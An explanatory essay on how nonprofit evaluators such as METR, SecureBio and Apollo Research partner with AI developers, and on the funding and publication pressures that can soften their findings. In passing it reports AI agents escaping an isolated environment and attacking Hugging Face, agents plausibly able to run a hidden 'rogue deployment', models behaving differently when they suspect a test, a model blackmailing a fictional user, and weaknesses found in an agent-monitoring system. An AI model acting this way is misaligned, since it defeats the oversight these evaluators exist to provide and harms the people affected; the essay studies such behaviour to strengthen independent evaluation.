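# Partnerships between nonprofits and AI developers in evaluation work, and whether their incentives can be aligned

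## What nonprofits and AI developers do together in testing models

AI developers, the companies that train large models, test them before release and increasingly while their own staff use them. Some nonprofits help by writing test questions or supplying knowledge that a software company lacks, for instance about viruses or farming. Others examine finished models, and since the autumn of 2026 a few have had people working inside the companies. The developer has most of the power in these partnerships. It controls the model, decides who may see it, often pays, and often has a say in what the nonprofit may publish. The public's understanding of what the strongest models can do, and of how carefully companies handle them, therefore depends a good deal on the terms the two sides agree on.

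### The vocabulary of testing

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. For example, they might record how far a model gets when asked to break into a practice computer network. A developer that learns from an evaluation that its model is very good at hacking may make it refuse hacking requests from the general public, and a developer that catches its model lying may disclose this or postpone the release.

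A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. One example is ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize. A system's score is the share of puzzles it solves. Once the puzzles are public, a good score may only mean that somebody prepared for those particular puzzles. The benchmark's owner therefore keeps back a *held-out set*, test questions that the developer has not seen, to check scores on the questions it has seen. In the 2024 table in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9% of the public puzzles but only 5% of the held-out ones.

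*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. A model trained on a web page containing the answer key to a mathematics test, for example, can repeat the answers without being able to do the mathematics. ARC Prize's figures don't establish that contamination caused gaps like GPT-4o's. The biggest drop in the table, from 39% to 17%, was for icecuber, a hand-written search program with no training data to contaminate. Either its author had tuned it to the public puzzles or the hidden ones were harder. An entry by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt held steady at 42% and 43%, so the hidden puzzles can't have been much harder for every system. A held-out set can therefore reveal several kinds of over-preparation without showing which kind occurred.

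A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation that tests a model or a company without being its developer or customer. The best-known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic argued there that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR's reviewers had access to non-public material from Anthropic. An outsider with only the published text could have criticised the argument as thin, but could not have known whether the missing evidence existed.

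The people who run these tests disagree about how much the results can establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, and Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, still counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Both views can be right. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, records of its behavior in ordinary use become more valuable, and only the developer has those.

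### Four forms of partnership

In the simplest arrangement, a developer pays a nonprofit to write a test, as when OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research institute, for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The nonprofit can do this without access to an unreleased model. The sensitive issue is who holds the questions and answers.

In other partnerships, the nonprofit is a *domain partner* that supplies the knowledge of a field that the developer needs. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, plays this role for Anthropic. According to an online profile of the organisation, *SecureBio*, it helped develop several of the tests Anthropic used to judge whether its Claude Mythos Preview model could help someone make a biological weapon. In one test, the model answers multiple-choice virology questions that combine text with images. In another, which SecureBio built with Deloitte and Signature Science, the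 model works through the many steps needed to acquire a dangerous virus. In a third, it must design DNA fragments that assemble into a virus but get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic's engineers could easily run this third test, but writing it takes someone who knows how the screening works and what a competent attacker would try. The same arrangement exists outside weapons testing, for instance in Samiksha, a project that tests models on questions from Indian communities.

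A nonprofit may also test the developer's model itself shortly before release. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model and disclosed the conditions, which NPR described. OpenAI agreed to a test period of five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects that to get worse.

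Testing just before release also comes too late for some risks. In January 2025, METR argued that models can be dangerous before public release because developers already use them internally. The most ambitious response so far is the *embedded evaluator*, a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although some material, such as customer data, stays off limits. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders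 to examine the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

The same few organisations take part in more than one of these arrangements. SecureBio writes tests for Anthropic, tests models for OpenAI, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Some work doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic develops its systems, which put the speed at about twice that of a year earlier. METR based the analysis on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, described the project as separate from the embedded evaluators. As far as his description goes, METR studied the company and did not ask for any model to be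 tested.

The nonprofit needs very different things from the developer in these cases. Someone writing a benchmark needs money, which can come from any funder. A pre-release tester needs enough days with the model, which only the developer can provide. An embedded team needs months of access to the company's records and to employees who will speak candidly.

### From informal pilots to the pledges of 2026

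METR grew out of a project that Beth Barnes started after leaving her job as a researcher at OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She left partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She told TIME that she had also been among OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. The project began as ARC Evals, within the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023.

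Early evaluations tested whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power and using it to run more copies. METR's researchers try hard to make the model succeed. They look for the prompts that bring out its best performance, give it useful tools, and train it further on component skills such as searching through many files. If the model still falls far short, they are fairly confident that neither it nor a slightly stronger model could replicate itself after release. If they skip one of these steps, the conclusion is weaker, because someone else might take that step later.

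OpenAI gave ARC Evals early access to several versions of GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. According to OpenAI's system card (the document that a developer publishes about a new model), the evaluators could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. The card states that a reliable judgement about the launched model would require both fine-tuning and access to the released version.

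METR worked with Anthropic on similar terms, and it has since asked people not to say that it "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It describes those exercises as research collaborations, or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. Its staff worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither the right nor the duty to report their findings outside the labs, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would count in the decision to release. METR added that its priority was the science of evaluation, which did not require it to be an auditor. It is unusual for an organisation to disclaim such a prestigious label. METR's account also gives a decent way to judge later arrangements, by whether the evaluators had the real model, whether they could publish, and whether anyone had to consider their findings.

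By those standards, METR's access improved a good deal over the next three years. From October 2025 it published reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. A METR staff member then spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and found several new weaknesses. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in spring 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing.

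The subject then became political. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help investigate, and METR took no payment. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", as NPR reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

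On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and committed his company to giving third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) quotes both statements. Unlike Amodei, Altman did not say the access would be permanent. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR a month later, it also used the term "employee-like".

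On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

Accenture, a for-profit consulting firm, had by then become Anthropic's first embedded partner. METR's team followed in October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and presented them as part of its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that short pilots with limited access fall well short of what Altman had promised in September. Three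 safety researchers OpenAI had fired the month before shared his view of the agreements.

### How small the nonprofits are

METR had 20 employees in early 2024, when TIME described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. By October 2026 it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, compared with thousands at the leading labs, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Its funding has grown much faster than its staff. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

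The $71 million METR raised in six months is a lot of money for a nonprofit, but it would cover less than two days of Anthropic's spending on computing power. That spending was at least $1.25 billion a month by June 2026, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI takes in $71 million in roughly half a day, based on annual sales of about $50 billion, the lower of the competing figures in Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight*. The rest of the evaluation field is small too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and some of those are businesses. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026.

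Donations alone won't close the gap, because researchers are also scarce. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough of them despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Placing a team of six, the size of the one now at Anthropic, in each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take 36 people, most of METR's full-time staff.

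## Working out what each side wants

A developer and a nonprofit can sign the same agreement while wanting quite different things from it. That difference often leads to later disputes over money, access or publication, so it helps if both sides state what they want before anyone drafts a contract.

### What a developer gains

Developers have their own testing teams, who know the models better than any outsider, but they still have reasons to bring in a nonprofit. A score on a held-out set gives their engineers a clean measurement. The nonprofit may also know things the company doesn't, as SecureBio does about viruses, or may ask better questions. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, its follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI gave a similar reason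 for the embedded assessments it announced in November. According to ITPro, the company expects the assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

A company that vouches for its own product also has a credibility problem. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this conflict of interest among the main difficulties in deciding who should build the tests. Sam Altman said at a conference in November that an outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

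Developers also benefit commercially from good scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how most customers use published scores as a proxy because they cannot judge a model's abilities directly, and how investors put more money into high scorers. A respected nonprofit's benchmark is therefore good advertising for a developer that does well on it.

These benefits don't all come from the same kind of evaluator. An engineer looking for failures wants the harshest tester available and a private report, while launch staff want a respected name and no embarrassing headlines. So a company that says it wants rigorous outside testing may be sincere about the private report but much less keen on a public one.

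### What a nonprofit gains

METR is a useful case because it has turned down the most obvious benefit, money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it access to models and "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text developers use to measure and bill model use), which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR has also gained influence. It worked out an early method for tying a company's planned safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea, which they might not have taken from an organisation they regarded as hostile.

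All of this serves METR's mission of publishing evidence about AI risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. But METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. Refusing a developer's money therefore removes only one source of pressure, because the developer can still withdraw its models.

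### Five mismatches

The most obvious mismatch is that the nonprofit's mission requires it to publish what it finds, while the developer would like the findings to be favourable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

METR has been unusually open about how this works in practice. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four participating companies could drop out silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by the report, and dropping a claim you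 can't defend is normal good practice. Still, readers can't tell how often METR left something out to be tactful, and a regulator might have wanted comparisons between companies.

Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that an evaluator can also favour a client without meaning to. Fear of a lawsuit can have the same effect as fear of losing a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that legal risk gives evaluators a reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

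Alarming findings about a model's abilities can also suit its developer. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argued that they can help because a model that can scheme or hack is evidently a powerful one. They also do well in the press. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming (whether a model secretly works against people's wishes) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the researcher who led an Anthropic study in which a model threatened a fictional user with blackmail. He wanted to educate people about the risks, and saw no better way than a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". A nonprofit whose donors worry about catastrophe could also be drawn to alarming results, so the likely direction of bias depends on whose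 approval the evaluator needs.

Another mismatch arises because the developer chooses its evaluator. A nonprofit that insists on strict terms can lose the work to a competitor that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or receiving legal threats, according to literature surveyed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that under many of its November agreements, OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and selects the employees they may speak to. OpenAI responds that assessors may ask to speak to others.

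Secrecy is harder to judge, because developers often have good security and commercial reasons for it. According to the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is sensible, but the evidence for an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always be confidential too. A developer that wants to hide something can usually give a respectable reason, and the evaluator may be unable to tell whether it is the real one.

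Release dates set the two sides against each other even when neither has anything to hide. The developer loses sales, and perhaps its lead over a competitor, with each week of delay, but a shorter evaluation means fewer tests, as SecureBio found when its five days with Astra became four. Time pressure can also change the method. The three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI in total, and so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", Mother Jones reported.

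Finally, a test can become a training target. The nonprofit wants a score that tracks something real. The developer wants a higher score, and the quickest way to get one may be to train the model on whatever the test rewards. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which six developers competed for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The developers gradually learned what each benchmark rewarded and invested accordingly. The researchers then compared each score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs lay closest to that benchmark. When the simulated evaluator kept its questions and scoring weights private, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks and widened on a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and the gap partly follows from their assumptions, such as benchmarks that put more weight on coding and reasoning than customers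 do. Still, it is a useful warning that keeping questions secret, which many people treat as the cure, doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

### When softening a report pays

A small model makes the pressure over favourable findings easier to reason about. It is only illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an evaluator has found something embarrassing and can either report it candidly or soften it. Call the chance that the developer hires the evaluator again p_soft after a soft report and p_candid after a candid one. V is the value of that future work, d is the chance that somebody discovers the softening, and R is the loss of reputation if they do. Softening pays when

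(p_soft − p_candid) × V > d × R

If p_soft = 0.9, p_candid = 0.5, V = 300, d = 0.1 and R = 400, the evaluator gains (0.9 − 0.5) × 300 = 120 on average by softening, against an expected loss of 0.1 × 400 = 40, so it does much better by softening. The table keeps V and R fixed and varies the other three values.

| Situation | p_soft | p_candid | d | Gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
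| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 40 | Softening pays |
| Rehiring doesn't depend on findings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 40 | Candour pays |
| Discovery more likely | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 120 | 120 | Break-even |
| Some of each | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 60 | 80 | Candour pays |

If rehiring no longer depends on the findings, the gain disappears and even a small risk of discovery is enough to keep the evaluator honest. Raising d to 0.3 on its own only makes the evaluator indifferent, so discovery would have to be more likely still. The last row is probably the most useful for somebody negotiating a real agreement, because it combines two smaller changes, doubling d to 0.2 and raising p_candid to 0.7, which are enough together but not separately.

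For a nonprofit like METR, V is mostly future access rather than money, so refusing payment doesn't set it to zero. And d is likely to be low in this field, since rechecking a finding about an unreleased model requires the same access the original evaluator had. The formula also leaves out evaluators' commitment to their mission. People who took the job to prevent catastrophes would presumably be troubled by softening a report, which would make candour more attractive than the formula implies. But the formula assumes a deliberate choice, and an evaluator who shades a report unconsciously never weighs the consequences.

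Concern for reputation may not be enough to keep an evaluator honest, though people often argue that it is. Credit rating agencies made the same argument when critics blamed them for lax ratings before the subprime mortgage crisis. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examined it in a formal model and found that reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than the complex products it rates. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it always inflates its ratings. METR meets this condition for income, which comes from donors, but not for access, because only a handful of companies have the models it most needs to study.

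The closest thing to a field test comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the readings. Reported values clustered just under the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely showed a plant as compliant. Auditors could already lose their licence for cheating, but that threat had little effect.

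Researchers studied 473 plants and changed the audit terms for a random half. In that half, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool and sent a technical agency to recheck 20% of readings unannounced. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. The difference held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work in both groups, so it came from the terms and not from hiring more honest people. The plants under the new terms then cut their pollution.

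In the model, random assignment removes the link between findings and rehiring, and rechecks raise d. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped. The lesson also transfers imperfectly to AI evaluation. Another team can measure a chimney again two weeks later, and something similar is possible for a benchmark score, but no instrument can recheck a judgement that a company's safety argument is adequate.

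### Why a developer might want a harsh evaluator

Developers often don't benefit from soft evaluations, because a report that everybody dismisses reassures hardly anyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report the public trusts is worth 100 to a developer and one the public knows to be friendly is worth nothing. If outsiders can't tell the two apart and guess that half of all reports are friendly, they will value every report at 50. The developer gets 50 whichever evaluator it hires, and the candid one might embarrass it, so it hires the friendly one. Other developers reason the same way, the share of friendly reports rises, and the value of every report, including the honest ones, falls towards zero. If outsiders can tell the difference, the candid report is worth 100, which gives the developer a reason to accept delay and some bad news.

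Outsiders can't inspect the confidential evidence, so much depends on whether they can read the terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets minimum conditions that include full editorial control for the evaluator, disclosed conflicts of interest and no payments that depend on the outcome. A developer could publish its compliance with all of these without revealing anything about its models. When OpenAI announced its four agreements, critics found the weak points within a day because some of the evaluators had published their limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. By contrast, the press releases about Anthropic's partnership with Accenture did not mention that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to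 businesses, which readers learned from NPR.

An evaluator's record is the other visible sign. In May, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported part of its risk report. This presumably annoyed some people at Anthropic, but it also made any later approval from METR more valuable to the company, since outsiders now know that METR sometimes withholds it.

### Does evaluation achieve anything without laws?

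Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think that evaluation partnerships waste nonprofits' effort or even do harm. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities so that somebody will act on the results, but few laws require anyone to act, so a company can take credit for inviting testers and release the model anyway. In these critics' view, evaluators need the company's goodwill, so they avoid harsh public criticism and gradually become a kind of ally, while money and talented people go into testing instead of campaigning for laws. The critics add that a company should have to demonstrate safety first, whereas under this arrangement it may carry on until an outsider demonstrates a danger.

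Leicht, who thinks evaluations are important, worries that people will learn to ignore alarming test results if developers keep releasing the models and nothing bad happens. Sceptics can then cite each release as another false alarm. METR has also conceded part of the case. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it called for formal arrangements and guaranteed access for outside evaluators and said that it did not yet have them.

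The best reply is that legislators can more easily mandate outside assessments if organisations already know how to carry them out. California enacted two laws on independent verification bodies in September 2026, after several years of voluntary pilots, though it is plausible but hard to show that the pilots caused the laws. Published findings can also create political pressure on their own. METR's report on how far AI had sped up Anthropic's development led to fresh concern and calls for regulation, according to Boise State Public Radio. The burden of proof depends on the kind of evaluation. When METR reviews a company's own risk report, the company has to make the case and METR judges whether it is good enough, which is close to what the critics ask for.

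So the charge of futility seems too strong. The charge that evaluators turn into allies is harder to answer because it applies the softening model to politics. An evaluator that could lose access over an unflattering paragraph could also lose it over an unwelcome opinion about legislation. Nonprofits can at least check themselves by asking whether they would publicly support a law that their partner opposes. To counter habituation, Leicht proposes that the evaluator or a neutral body attach a recommendation to the results, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. A developer that ignored the recommendation would then have to do so publicly.

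### Do nonprofits' tests speed up AI development?

The other objection is that the tests mainly help developers build better products. Engineers need to know where their models fail, and a well-made benchmark shows them. Dave and colleagues observe that the lasting benchmarks have both defined what counts as progress and proposed a roadmap for later research. On this view, a charity that publishes a hard new test is doing free product research for some of the richest companies in the world. Some evaluators openly do this kind of work. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI debug its training runs, and the "primary audience" for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro reported.

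Defenders of benchmarks say developers would have built the tests anyway, or bought them from a firm like Vals AI. This is probably true for tests of coding or office work. But the defence is awkward for a nonprofit, because if the developer would have paid for the test, the donors' money bought very little. It works better as a rule for choosing projects, with nonprofits leaving commercially useful tests to people who have a commercial reason to make them.

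Keeping the questions secret helps somewhat because the developer gets no material to train on, but it still learns from its score. In the simulations Dave and colleagues describe, developers never saw the exact weights behind a benchmark, but each round they refined their guesses by comparing the score they expected with the score they got. It is hard to establish how much any of this speeds up real development, because nobody can observe the same industry without the benchmark.

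The answer also depends on what a test measures. Before accepting a commission, a nonprofit can check this by imagining that the developer trains its model until it gets full marks. That would mostly be good if the test measures whether a model resists spreading disinformation. But if it measures how long a model can keep hacking without human help, the nonprofit would have helped create the capability it wanted to warn people about.

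## Deciding who pays the evaluator and which ties to allow

Once a nonprofit has found a test worth doing, it needs somebody to pay for the people and the computing. The field has no settled system for funding independent evaluation, as Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced its deal with Accenture. For now each evaluator makes its own rules. METR refuses developers' money, Apollo Research charges developers, and Accenture takes their money for evaluation while doing other business with them.

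### Living on donations

Almost all of METR's funding comes from donations. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the largest AI models, on the risk of losing control of AI. The donors METR names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), which gave it its first large sum, several foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute, and pooled charitable funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR turns down money from employees of frontier developers, as well as money those employees direct to it from other sources. Without the second restriction, an engineer at Anthropic could put money into an account at another charity and ask that charity to pass it on.

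The rule extends no further than employees. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Extending the rule much further would be hard, since nearly everyone with a pension owns a little of Google, and a charity that refused every donor with technology shares would have few rich donors left. Still, a reader who hears that METR takes no money from AI companies might assume that it also refuses donors like Schmidt Sciences.

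The main advantage of donations is that METR loses no income when it annoys a developer, as it presumably did in May. METR says independent funding also lets it follow the research directions it finds most promising, whereas a developer would mostly pay for tests it could use. Donations also let METR study companies that would never hire it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. Three had no company involvement, and all three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

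The other 12 were partnerships, and they include every report on an American company's model, so METR still depends on developers for access.

Free tokens are a second dependence, and METR could do more to reduce this one. Only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model, and it would be odd to charge METR for testing it. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and a software company would have to pay for those tokens. An evaluator can reduce this dependence fairly cheaply by accepting free tokens only for tests of the donor's models and buying the rest at list price. If it can't afford that, it could at least publish what the tokens would have cost. As a hypothetical example, if an evaluator spends $30 million a year and uses free tokens with a list price of $6 million, developers are giving it the equivalent of a fifth of its budget, which most charities would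 consider a major donation.

Evaluators probably also become more dependent on developers as they automate their own work. An evaluator that routinely leaves its analysis to AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did with much of theirs, would slow down badly if a developer cut off its access, although it could switch to a competitor's models.

Relying on philanthropists has different drawbacks. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient", and METR's history bears out at least "unpredictable". Its $71 million arrived during six months of rising worry about AI, and donors who give out of worry may stop when it fades. Donors also influence which questions evaluators study. A donor who fears that humanity will lose control of AI will fund tests for that, and may have little interest in whether a model gives Kenyan farmers bad advice about pesticides. This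 affects the choice of subject more than the findings, so a reader won't notice it in any single report.

The forum proposal *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend critically on a single funder and that companies hold no board seats. A nonprofit can measure its dependence by calculating how long it could keep going without its largest funder. If that funder provides 40% of a $30 million budget, the nonprofit needs $12 million in reserve to operate unchanged for a year while it looks for a replacement. A nonprofit with enough reserve for only one month should expect people to doubt its criticism of that funder's friends.

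### Charging the developer

Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models scheme, generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it wants evaluation to become an industry like the larger, established ones, and thinks evaluators in such an industry should earn a fair price for their work. It is open to other arrangements once the field has matured.

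Apollo has a few rules to limit the resulting conflicts of interest. It turns down work if the pay depends on the results. Beyond its fees, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation take no part in evaluating it.

Fees have advantages over charity. They grow with demand, so an evaluator with more work can hire more people without waiting for a foundation's next grants. Donors can then spend their money on tests that no company would buy. An invoice is also easier to understand than a gift of tokens, because it has a price on it. That price needs to be fair, because the underpaid auditors in Gujarat could hardly make a profit without skipping the readings.

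A ban on pay that depends on results stops a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but it doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different evaluator after a bad one. In the softening model above, the evaluator's whole gain from softening came from keeping the next contract. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that evaluators relying on the large labs for revenue would have a reason to "start rubber-stamping stuff". It's also unclear what a fair market price means when the market has about half a dozen big buyers, several of which prefer friendly evaluators. An evaluator that charges fees should therefore publish the share of its income that comes from its largest client, which is a better measure of the pressure on it than the price of any one job.

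AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the day of the announcement, 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on what independence should require. They asked that evaluators have no frontier company as owner or governor, no other significant commercial business with one, and no payment that depends on their findings. They did not object to developers paying evaluators as such. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools seems to break the condition about other business, unless "significant" sets a high threshold.

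Anthropic's criteria from October are similar. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it easily meets the financial part, since even the full $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But Enron also provided only a small share of the revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

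### What happened in other industries

In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work. The total was well under 1% of the roughly $9.3 billion that Andersen earned worldwide, so the firm as a whole could have survived without Enron. But the partners in Houston who ran the account had built their careers on it. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. The following month, Andersen took Carl Bass, an in-house accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

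Andersen also advised on the deals it later had to check. The committee that Enron's board appointed to investigate, led by William Powers, reported in 2002 that Andersen had billed $5.7 million, on top of its normal audit fees, for advice on two groups of partnerships that Enron used to disguise its finances.

So what matters about Accenture is how much the people who evaluate Anthropic, and their managers, depend on Anthropic. Those people work in Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, where the figure may be quite different from 0.3%. Andersen also had staff permanently in Enron's building, which gave them excellent access but didn't make them any more sceptical. Embedded evaluators will similarly sit in the developer's offices for months, though some of them, like METR's, have the advantage over Andersen of not taking a fee.

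Enron is a single case, chosen because it went wrong, and wider studies of auditing give a less clear picture. Koivula and Tlaie write that research on financial auditing shows such incentives "systematically bias" findings in management's favour. But in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between how much auditors earned from consulting for financially distressed companies and how likely they were to warn that those companies might not survive. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and the loss of their reputation more than the loss of a client. That fits the softening model, since somebody will very likely look into the auditor's work if a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit. Few AI evaluations get such a public check, so the reassuring result probably carries over less well than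 the finding of bias.

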